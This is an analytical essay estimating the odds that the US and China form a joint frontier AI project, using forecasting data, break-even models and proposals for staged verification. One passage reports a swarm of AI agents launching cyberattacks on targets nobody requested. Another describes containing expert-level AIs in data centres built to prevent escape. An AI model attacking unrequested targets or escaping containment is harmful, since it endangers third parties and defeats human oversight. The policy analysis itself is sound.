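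Small errors also compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four pessimistic figures raises the overall chance from 0.9% to 3.4%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how multiplying estimates can make an event look very unlikely even though each one seems moderate, and warns that adding up alternative routes can make an event look too likely. For example, giving a 5% chance to each of five ways a joint project might begin, such as an accident, a company merger or a safety institute that gradually expands, produces a total of 25%. This sum ignores the overlap between routes, and anyone can raise it by thinking of a sixth.

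### What forecasters expect

The published forecasts closest to the signature step are on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict events. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) is about a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* is almost the same question, except that both countries only have to sign.

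| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Both are party to a treaty | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Both have signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both have signed a treaty | October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

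Signing a treaty should be more likely than becoming a party to it, because a country usually has to ratify a treaty before becoming a party. The United States and China both signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but neither has ratified it. The October 2025 figures from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* imply a 62% chance (16 ÷ 26) that both countries would also be bound by an AI treaty if both signed it by 2030. That is close to the pessimistic figure for launch, though ratifying a treaty is a different step from paying for a laboratory.

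Few people answered these questions. The signing forecast for 2040 fell by 21 percentage points in nine months, while the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 26. In a group this small, a few new members can change the result a lot.

A newer question, on whether the United States and China will agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development, is more relevant because a workable joint project would need such limits. The question, which appears beside Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*, drew 144 forecasters, and the forecast in June 2026 was 9%.

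The next month, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a new international organisation focused on AI safety would form before 2029 with at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies. Such an organisation could form without China and without restricting anyone. An agreement that included China and imposed real limits looked about a quarter as likely over the same period.

Hardly anyone has forecast joint development. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will China and the US become AI partners in 2026?*, a market that uses play money, put the chance at 16%. One trader, apparently a bot, put it at about 8%. But the market would also resolve to yes if the US lifted its controls on advanced chips or if two private companies formed a partnership. Few people had traded, and the US government has since tightened the chip controls. The market's price is therefore very weak evidence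 about a project run by both governments.

Foreign policy experts are pessimistic about AI governance in general. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The survey received 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how coherent they expected the world's AI rules to be in 2035. The median score was 29, and more than 80% of scores were below 50.

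The largest group of survey respondents thought that a US–China agreement was the most likely starting point for a binding agreement among many countries. They could think this without expecting a US–China agreement, and the survey gives no probability for one. Brandt and Segal call it "a dim prospect" in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*.

That article also says that over 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results support only the weaker claim that over 70% think an accident would make governance more coherent if one happened. This is still a reason to raise the negotiation figure after an accident. But 84% of respondents who gave their location were in North America and only 3% were in East Asia, so the survey is a poor guide to how Beijing would react.

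### Forecasts about AI and nuclear weapons

Professional forecasters have also studied relations between the two countries. In 2022 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, began working with Metaculus to estimate whether confidence-building measures would succeed. These are steps, such as hotlines, that reassure a rival or prevent misunderstandings. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) published the first results that September. It gives probabilities only for the dangers such measures might reduce, not for whether any measure would be agreed or would work.

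The forecasters estimated a 19% chance of an air or sea incident with military casualties between American and Chinese forces before 2028. They estimated a 5% chance that China would abandon its pledge of no first use of nuclear weapons over the same period.

At the yearly rate implied by the 19%, a four-year joint project would have about a 15% chance of facing such an incident. If half of these incidents ended the project, that alone would lower its chance of holding by seven or eight percentage points, which is about a quarter of the total risk of failure in the optimistic case.

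The forecasters also considered whether each country would build neural networks, the technology behind modern AI, into its nuclear command systems by 2028. The question required public evidence by 2038, so the forecast was higher for the United States (20%) than for China (15%), even though the forecasters thought China was more likely to do it. One forecaster gave China a 70% chance of doing it and a 15% chance of the public finding out, which multiply to about 10%. For the United States, the same forecaster's figures were 60% and 35%, or 21%.

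A forecast of cheating on a joint project would have the same problem if it depended on public reports. It would leave out cheating that nobody discovered, so the project would look safer than it was.

### From a treaty to a joint project

None of the treaty forecasts can be used as the probability of a joint project. They could overstate it, because two countries could join a treaty that monitors AI development by agreeing to report their largest training runs, and still continue to race. To a lesser extent, they could also understate it, because a president could set up a joint project through an executive agreement, which might not count as a treaty.

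The question about limiting frontier AI is the best starting point, but it needs three adjustments to give the chance that a joint project forms. The first is to match the deadlines by extending the question's from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. If the yearly chance stays the same, a 9% chance over the two and a half years from June 2026 to the end of 2028 becomes about 16% by the end of 2030.

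The next step is to estimate what share of such agreements would include a joint project. Most would probably only set limits, such as a cap on the size of training runs, because limits alone leave much less to negotiate. But the offer of a shared project might be what persuades the two governments to accept limits. A share between 10% and 30% seems reasonable, but this is a guess and the weakest part of the calculation.

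The last adjustment is the chance of launch, taken from the two cases above:

Low estimate: 16% × 10% × 60% = about 1%

High estimate: 16% × 30% × 80% = about 4%

The pessimistic case's 1.8% chance of formation is inside this range, and the optimistic case's 16% is far above it. The optimistic case also implies a 20% chance that the two countries sign a joint project (40% × 50%), which is higher than the forecasters' 16% chance that they agree on any limits at all. So anyone who accepts the optimistic figures has to explain why the forecasters were wrong.

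One possible explanation is that the 9% figure came before the September and November summits. If those meetings doubled it to 18%, the chance of an agreement on limits by the end of 2030 would be about 30%, and the high estimate for formation would rise to about 7%, still less than half of 16%.

The two countries might also set up a joint lab without limiting outside training, as Goldstein and Salib propose. That agreement would be easier to sign, but a 70% chance of it holding would be much harder to defend.

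Even if the optimistic figures are right, the project has a 16% chance of forming. That is just above the 15% break-even calculated earlier for a project with a 70% chance of holding, and well below the 31% required when the model links the two countries' dates.

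## How far the estimates can be trusted

The optimistic estimate of 16% is one point above the lower break-even figure of 15%, but that difference is meaningful only if the estimates are accurate to about one point. The record of political forecasting doesn't support expecting such accuracy for an event this unusual, especially when nobody could confirm success until about 2035.

### What forecasters can do at one year and at ten

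The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of political forecasting between 1984 and 2003. In it, 284 experts made 28,000 predictions about politics and economics, according to his University of Pennsylvania page, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. The predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple formulas that extended existing trends. Experts with a high media profile tended to do worse than less famous ones.

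People often overstate this result by citing it as proof that experts can't forecast at all. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that the study gave its experts little reason to do their best, because it promised them anonymity and had no public winners. From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a real forecasting competition, and the Good Judgment Project, a team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it easily.

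The team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%. The team put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite groups. These "superforecasters" did not slip back towards the average the following year, which they would have done if they had merely been lucky.

Political forecasting is a real skill, but the competition tested it on questions very unlike this one. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that most of the questions concerned events between a month and a year away, and that the organisers picked questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10% and 90%. Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) reports that most of the winning team's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. A joint project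 is years away, and the treaty forecasts suggest only a 1% to 4% chance that it forms, which is below the range the organisers chose.

There is much less evidence about forecasts ten years ahead. Muehlhauser quotes Tetlock as saying that nobody had shown forecasters could predict that far ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, 2023). The forecasters had estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which countries' borders would change.

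The table gives Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| New nuclear powers: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
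| New nuclear powers: always giving the true average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Border changes: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Border changes: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Border changes: always giving the true average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

At ten years, both groups still beat the average rate, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. Specialists on nuclear weapons kept a clear advantage at 25 years, while specialists on borders never had one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of bomb-building gives forecasters firmer principles to work from than the politics of secession does. The question of whether two rivals will sign a treaty looks more like the border questions.

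This is encouraging, but the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. The answer scale moved in steps of 10%, so a forecaster who saw a 4% chance had to write either zero or 10%. About 65% of answers were zero. The results therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 4% one.

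*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and subject experts badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 of them in 2022 to predict threats to humanity, and it has since checked the 38 of its 172 questions that now have answers. Superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that language models went on to reach on three standard tests, and a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Across these four results, the superforecasters' average probability was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%.

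These forecasts failed within about three years, whereas the nuclear specialists' forecasts were still doing well after 25. But technology doesn't always arrive earlier than forecast. The same people greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the real figure was 0.01 million.

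Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. Asking the forecasters with the best short-term records therefore wouldn't settle how dangerous a race would be, because they disagree about it too.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) cites an analysis in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14% of those 11 years or more ahead. These percentages are hard to interpret because, as Muehlhauser found, long-range forecasters rarely gave probabilities. A 14% success rate would be respectable if they thought the events were 14% likely.

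Skill at forecasting one year ahead is fair evidence of skill at forecasting ten years ahead when the subject changes slowly and specialists understand what drives it. For a joint AI project it is weak evidence, because the outcome depends on both slow diplomacy and very fast technology. If AI again advances faster than forecasters expect, governments may become frightened sooner, which makes talks more likely, but they will also have less time to finish them.

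Waiting should make the estimates somewhat more accurate. niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, an earlier study of two public forecasting sites, found that forecasts on a given question became more accurate as its resolution date approached. Comparisons between different questions gave mixed results, so a distant deadline doesn't always make a question harder to forecast.

### Reasons to doubt these estimates in particular

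Forecasts about a joint project have weaknesses that most of the forecasts above didn't. The nuclear specialists of 1997 could ask whether each country had a weapons programme, whether it felt threatened and whether outsiders could talk it out of building a bomb, because earlier cases had shown that these factors mattered. Nobody has a tested list for predicting whether rivals will merge their most valuable technology, since no pair of rivals has ever done it.

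The choice of reference class is also open to dispute, and it can change the estimate greatly even when everyone agrees on the facts. Tetlock and colleagues' 1988 list had 21 candidates for nuclear status, three of which declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If the list had included all the world's roughly 200 countries, the rate would have been 1.5%. Leaving Iceland and Fiji off a list of nuclear suspects is easy to defend, but it is much harder to decide whether Reagan's offer to share a missile shield belongs on a list of attempted joint projects.

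The inputs to the break-even calculation are mostly guesses by one person, niplav. Combining many people's guesses usually helps. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's. No group has done this for niplav's inputs or for the four steps of the optimistic and pessimistic cases, so individual errors have not cancelled out. Averaging also wouldn't remove errors that everyone shares, and even the median forecaster in 2022 underestimated AI.

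Some of the sources also have reasons to prefer certain answers, though they may all be sincere. Goldstein and Salib are arguing for their own proposal when they discuss a joint lab. Barnett and Scher work for an institute that campaigns for a halt. Anthropic sells frontier AI and wants to stay ahead of China.

People with a stake in an answer don't always err in the direction that would benefit them. Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists exaggerated the danger of new nuclear powers less than other forecasters did, though they had thought the specialists might exaggerate it more because alarm makes their field look important. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But these specialists answered anonymously, and someone who publishes an estimate in support of a plan has more to gain from it.

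Public forecasts may overestimate the chance that events will happen. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found this bias in forecasts on Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, and it seemed stronger for questions that took longer to resolve. If it also affects forecasts about AI agreements, the 9% forecast for a deal on limits is more likely to be too high than too low.

### Whether the numbers are false precision

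One commenter on niplav's post raised the more basic objection that niplav had picked so many inputs arbitrarily that calculation was futile. The commenter thought it would be just as good to list the possible futures from best to worst, and that anything more was false precision.

niplav replied that a list of preferences isn't enough to choose an action, because a choice also depends on how likely each future is. niplav added that people who try harder to estimate something should, on average, end up closer to the truth. The post had invited readers to criticise its numbers and calculate their own. When another commenter disliked the model enough to want to build a rival one, niplav said that the post had achieved its purpose.

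niplav is right about the commenter's alternative. Linking the two countries' dates doesn't change the order of the futures from best to worst, but it raises the break-even probability from 13% to 38% for a country that would abstain after a failure. Someone who knew only the order couldn't tell whether a 20% chance of success was enough to justify trying.

The objection does undermine the model's result that racing narrowly beats abstaining, because changing one guessed risk by four percentage points would erase the difference. Another commenter had independently built a similar model in which racing came out worse, and had to use strained inputs to reverse that result. Since two careful amateurs got opposite answers, the third decimal place of niplav's scores is meaningless, and even the ranking of the two strategies is in doubt.

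niplav's defence also has some evidence behind it. Because the post included the code, readers could see that it drew the two countries' dates separately, and that it never let the United States return to racing after failed talks. An essay arguing for the same conclusion in words could have contained both mistakes without anyone noticing. But a model that people can correct isn't yet a correct one. Fixing those two faults moved the threshold a great deal, first up and then down, and there is no particular reason to think that readers have found the last one.

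Giving a number for each step also reveals disagreements that a single total hides. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study, one forecaster in 1997 gives North Korea a 20% chance of surviving for ten years and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Another gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of getting the bomb if it does. Both put the chance that it survives and gets the bomb at 18%, but they would react to the same news in opposite ways. Likewise, two people could agree that a joint project has a 2% chance of forming, but if one thinks that talks will probably never start and the other thinks that they will start and probably fail, they should look for different evidence.

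### How an estimate can change the odds

The chance of a joint project, unlike the chance of rain, depends partly on the forecasts. If officials read that a project has almost no chance, they are less likely to draft a design or pay for research on inspections, and without those things its chance is lower.

In a trust dilemma the effect can be extreme. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country does better to hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will too. If each government puts that chance at 15%, both hold back and cooperation succeeds. If each puts it at 8%, perhaps after reading a pessimistic intelligence report, both race, even though the countries, payoffs and technology are the same. Each then concludes that the report was right, although it helped cause the race.

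The writer Gwern raises a similar problem in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. People who want the United States to race may create the arms race they say they are trying to avoid.

Pessimism doesn't always cause the failure that follows it. American officials had given up on international atomic control by the middle of 1946, but they were probably right to, because Stalin was already set on building a bomb. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever it expects the other to do, so an optimistic forecast won't help. A number on a forecasting website is also unlikely to change Xi's mind, but it has a better chance of influencing the officials, funders and researchers who decide whether anybody prepares a workable plan.

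The four-step estimates include the chance that neither government ever seriously tries, but a government deciding whether to try needs to know how likely success is if it does. Once talks have begun, the chance that a project forms is 30% × 60% = 18% in the pessimistic case and 50% × 80% = 40% in the optimistic one. A serious American attempt would make talks more likely without guaranteeing them, so its chance of producing a project would lie between 1.8% and 18% in the pessimistic case and between 16% and 40% in the optimistic one. A forecast that the project probably won't happen could therefore be right and still understate the chance that an American attempt would succeed.

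If confidence improves the odds, advocates may be tempted to state more confidence than they have. Tetlock and colleagues say people quite commonly shade their forecasts to avoid the mistake they would find more distasteful. Anyone who believes that a race could end in extinction will think it far worse to discourage a project that might have worked than to encourage one that fails.

Overstating the odds also does harm. Suppose advocates tell a government that a project has a 70% chance of holding when the real chance is 50%. In the linked version of niplav's model, signing at 50% lowers the expected value for the United States from 0.821 to 0.79, because secret betrayal is too likely. A government that discovers it was misled may also refuse the next proposal, even if that one is sound.

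Forecasters can encourage effort more honestly by publishing two forecasts, one of what will happen if the governments carry on as they are, and one of what will happen if they make a specific attempt, such as offering a trial inspection. The first can be as gloomy as the evidence requires without implying that trying is pointless. People can check the second only if the governments make the attempt, so forecasters should explain their reasoning in enough detail for others to criticise it.

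### When the imprecision matters

An uncertain estimate can still be enough to make a decision if every plausible value leads to the same choice. The table below compares the two cases with the break-even figures. It uses the linked version of niplav's model, in which racing is worth 0.821, and assumes a 2% extinction risk in the joint project and a value of 0.6 for a betrayed project.

| | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
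|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project forms | 1.8% | 16% |
| Chance of holding | 50% | 70% |
| Value of an agreement | 0.79 | 0.866 |
| Break-even if a failed attempt costs 0.02 | Never worth trying | 31% |
| Break-even if a failed attempt costs 0.002 | Never worth trying | 4% |

If the loss from a failed attempt is 0.02, trying isn't justified in either case. Working out whether the chance of formation is nearer 2% or 16% wouldn't change that, because the whole range is below the 31% needed to justify an attempt.

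Now suppose that a failed attempt costs only 0.002. In the optimistic case, the break-even probability falls from

0.02 ÷ (0.866 − 0.821 + 0.02) = 31%

to

0.002 ÷ (0.866 − 0.821 + 0.002) = 4%

The 16% chance is now four times what is needed, so the United States should try, although neither the project nor its chance of forming has improved. In the model, a loss of 0.002 equals losing about two weeks of a one-year lead, instead of four months. It seems a country could keep the loss that small if it kept working at full speed during the talks and revealed no technical secrets. The loss might be even smaller if China turned the offer down.

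These answers don't depend on the assumption that the United States has a one-year lead. If its lead is only six months, as recent estimates suggest, the thresholds in the optimistic case are 21% and 2.5%, and 16% still falls between them.

Lowering the cost of an attempt would not justify it under the pessimistic estimates, because the risk of betrayal is too high. They give a signed agreement a 50% chance of holding, below the 58% minimum. Signing would then leave the United States worse off on average, so even a free attempt with a 90% chance of a signature would be a bad idea.

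Someone unsure which of the two cases is right can weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. At the lower cost, trying raises expected value by about 0.0055 if the optimistic case is right and lowers it by about 0.0025 if the pessimistic one is, so trying is worthwhile for anyone who gives the optimistic case at least about a one-in-three chance. The possible gain is small, roughly equal to reducing the extinction risk of a race by 0.6 percentage points, though few policies could achieve even that much. At the higher cost, trying lowers expected value in both cases.

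The threshold is lower for people who see more danger in racing. For someone who shares Kokotajlo's fears and is sure that the project would hold, it was calculated earlier as 5%. The range from 1.8% to 16% includes 5%, so for that person a better forecast of whether the governments would sign could change the decision.

For most other combinations, the loss from a failed attempt and the project's chance of holding deserve study first. If the chance of formation is 16% and failure would mean a loss of 0.02, an attempt is justified only if the project has at least an 86% chance of holding. If the loss would be 0.002, a 61% chance is enough. The loss and the chance of holding are also easier to investigate than the politics of 2030. The United States can decide for itself what to reveal and whether to slow down during talks, and engineers can test how reliably inspectors find hidden chips.

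## Choosing steps while the odds are uncertain

The United States and China can put off choosing between a joint project and a race. They can start with a small joint step, see how the other side behaves, and then decide on the next one. If the first step goes badly, each can still race, having lost little. A first step can also make later ones more likely to succeed, because two countries that have built inspection equipment together can check each other's promises more easily.

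### Why exploring can pay when committing doesn't

Suppose China would join a joint project tomorrow, but the United States doesn't know whether it would be a reliable partner. As invented figures, take a 50% chance that China is reliable, an 80% chance that the project holds if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. In the linked version of niplav's model, racing is worth 0.821, a project that holds is worth 0.98, and a betrayed project is worth 0.6.

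Overall, the project has a 50% chance of holding, so signing is worth 0.79. The United States should refuse.

Suppose the two countries can first run a trial in which each opens several data centres to the other's inspectors at short notice. A reliable partner passes 80% of the time and an unreliable one 30%. Running the trial lowers the payoff by 0.002, and the United States signs only if China passes.

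Chance that China passes: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

Chance that it is reliable if it passes: 0.4 ÷ 0.55 = 72.7%

Chance of holding after a pass: 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.2 = 63.6%

Value of signing after a pass: 0.636 × 0.98 + 0.364 × 0.6 = 0.842

Value of running the trial: 0.55 × 0.842 + 0.45 × 0.821 − 0.002 = about 0.83

So the trial is worth slightly more than racing, although signing at once is worth less. China might still refuse to sign after a successful trial. Ignoring the cost of further negotiations, the trial is worth running if China would then have at least about a 17% chance of signing.

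The trial is too easy to be worth running if an unreliable partner would pass it more than about 43% of the time, because the United States would learn too little from the result. A country that planned to cheat would readily attend meetings, so attendance is little evidence that a partner is reliable. Access to its data centres would be better evidence, because a cheating country would be much more reluctant to grant it.

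A trial can also change the project itself. If it produced better inspections that raised the chance that an agreement would hold from 50% to 65%, the agreement would be worth 0.847, more than racing, even if the United States had learned nothing about China's intentions.

### Five steps, from warnings to a shared frontier model

The two governments have begun the first step, incident reporting, by agreeing on a dialogue and a channel. Incident reporting would give them early warning when an AI system does something dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants both governments to define in advance what counts as a "genuine security threat", one serious enough to justify slowing development.

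The two governments could start with a real case. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. Each government could separately write down whether it would have sent an alert. If their answers differed, they would know what to negotiate next.

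The main risk is that an alert describes a weakness the other side can exploit. If one government learned about a serious incident from the newspapers, that would be a clear sign of failure, though the cause might be incompetence rather than bad faith. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response.

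Shared safety research would come next. It could make AI safer in both countries, but some of it would also make AI more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives two examples. Developers could train a model to carry out cyberattacks by using a test designed to measure that ability. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, and these help developers who are short of chips.

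*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) judges research areas by how far cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols (agreed procedures for handling AI safely) may be suitable for cooperation. By the same criteria, joint work on cyberattack tests should probably wait.

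Research ties may also survive worsening political relations. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes them as resilient while cooperation between the governments collapsed, though with limited influence on policy. This step would be failing if one side contributed only work it had already published, or if its researchers kept asking about training methods unrelated to safety.

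The third step is to build verification tools together. Some of this needs no new technology. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Equipment that shows what the chips are doing would take longer. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the Kokotajlo interview.

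Working on the tools together gives each country a reason to trust them, but it also shows each how to defeat them. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report, also notes that negative claims are harder to prove. A country can show inspectors a data centre, but it can't show them that it has no others. Trials with hidden chips would show how serious this problem is. If inspectors kept missing the chips, or one government kept adding sites to a list of places they couldn't visit, the two countries shouldn't go further.

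A small joint laboratory would then test whether the two countries can run anything together. It could train models well below the frontier, on a budget closer to the Clean Energy Research Center's than to an AI company's. The models would matter much less than whether both governments could approve the staff, settle disputes over voting and custody of the weights, and stop a training run when either side asked. Espionage would be a risk, though there would be little worth stealing. If the laboratory couldn't get visas and export licences for 50 researchers, a frontier project would have no chance of getting them for thousands.

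Only the last step, shared frontier development, brings the main benefit of ending the race, but it also brings nearly all the danger of betrayal. It is also the only step that requires limits on training outside the project. Warning signs would include an unreported data centre or an outside model that matched the project's best.

### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a staged agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, as Gan summarises it, the two countries would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

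Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a plan in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side can audit. From the early 2030s, existing companies would train stronger models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. During the pause, expert-level AIs would work on making superintelligence safe, inside data centres designed to stop them escaping.

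The plan projects that 98.5% of existing chips would be found. By its calculations, a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one reason not to go too slowly. Another is that better chips and methods might eventually let someone train a dangerous model on a few scattered computers, which no inspector could find.

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. The forecasters give a 9% chance to a deal on frontier limits before 2029, which is within that range, although the authors had more reason to be optimistic.

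A joint project would need much of the same machinery:

| Part of Plan A | Would a joint project need it? |
|---|---|
| Counting existing chips and tracking new ones | Yes, to find secret rival projects |
| Auditing data centres | Yes, including those that only run finished models |
| A shared ceiling on capabilities | Yes for outside developers; the project could set its own pace |
| Making frontier research public | No, the partners could share it only with each other |
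| Power to disable the other side's new data centres | Probably, in case the partners split up |
| A pause in 2035 | Not on a fixed date, but the project would need the power to stop |

A joint project would also need decision procedures, which Plan A may lack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures, though it covers monitoring and each side's power to destroy the other's computing in detail. Countries with separate companies might manage without them for a while, but a joint project couldn't start its first training run until somebody had the authority to approve it.

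If the deal collapses after years of chip-building, the extra chips could speed up the race that follows. The power to disable data centres guards against this. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that how much this matters depends on how dangerous the race was to begin with. If the race was already 99% likely to cause extinction, making it faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk was 10%, and a shortage of computing power would have prevented an intelligence explosion, the extra chips could cause the disaster the deal was meant to prevent.

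### What people in the AI companies want

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development (quoted in SmarterX).

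Their request fits the third step, building verification tools. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or a joint project. As in the two-stage example, the reasoning is that governments should pay for the tools now so that they can choose later. IFP, an American think tank, applies this reasoning to China and recommends using the existing dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare verification measures.

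In a September essay, Amodei went further and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever others did. These evaluations could give the US and China a working model for inspecting a laboratory, though China would presumably want some inspectors of its own.

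But Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". It supports the incident channel and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. These positions support the early steps but are very hard to combine with a joint project, which would give China the best American models.

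China's Commerce Ministry called the September essay proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). One Chinese commentator complained that Amodei accepted the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead.

The complaint describes the policy fairly, but it doesn't show that the policy would fail. Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal. Both favor keeping pressure on China for now, but they differ on whether the United States should eventually trade that pressure away. A joint project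 is possible only if the United States is willing to do so.

### Three objections to going step by step

China could use the talks as cover for catching up. Dave Friedman makes a related criticism of Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would have little reason to accept a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage.

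This objection is strong against the last step but weak against the first three, which don't require the United States to slow down or reveal how it trains its models. Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because the Chinese won't. Even if he is right, both countries can test an incident channel or count chips while developing AI at full speed.

Small steps might also replace large ones. After announcing a hotline, the two presidents may feel that they have dealt with AI, and officials may protect a modest programme by keeping it away from difficult work. The best way to prevent this is to set a deadline for each step and decide in advance what should follow it. Even then, some steps will probably lead nowhere. A working hotline is useful even if nothing follows it, but a research centre that exists mainly for publicity may do harm by using up the political will needed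 for inspections.

The hardest objection to answer is that going slowly may waste the time when agreement is possible. If each of the first four steps took a year, starting in January 2027, shared frontier development would begin in 2031, about two years after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research. In Gan's model, an agreement also becomes harder to enforce as computing power grows.

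So the steps have to overlap. The verification equipment in Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, which is a good reason to start before anyone has agreed what it will verify. Lawyers could draft voting and custody rules for the small laboratory at the same time. Kokotajlo compares the coordination he wants to that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff planned together constantly while the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project.

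Kokotajlo would also save time by having the United States act first. He now thinks it should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Gan's scenario gives this some support, since copying the leader initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. But in the same model, some domestic rules that make the leader's AI safer raise global risk, because they slow the leader near the end, when the follower can catch up. Regulating at home first therefore makes most sense early on, with a deadline for China to respond.

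### When to go on, hold or withdraw

Officials should write down their conditions before a step begins, because people who have spent two years on a project find reasons to continue it. The thresholds below are suggestions that officials could reasonably change.

| Step | Go on if | Hold if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Both sides answer a test alert within a day and agree on a list of reportable incidents | One side misses a test, or there is no list after six months | One side knowingly sends a false alert, or exploits a weakness that the other reported |
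| Shared safety research | Both countries use the results | One side contributes almost nothing new | One side uses the work to steal weights or training methods |
| Verification tools | Inspectors find at least eight out of ten hidden batches of chips | They find fewer, but are improving | One side tampers with the equipment or bars inspectors from agreed sites |
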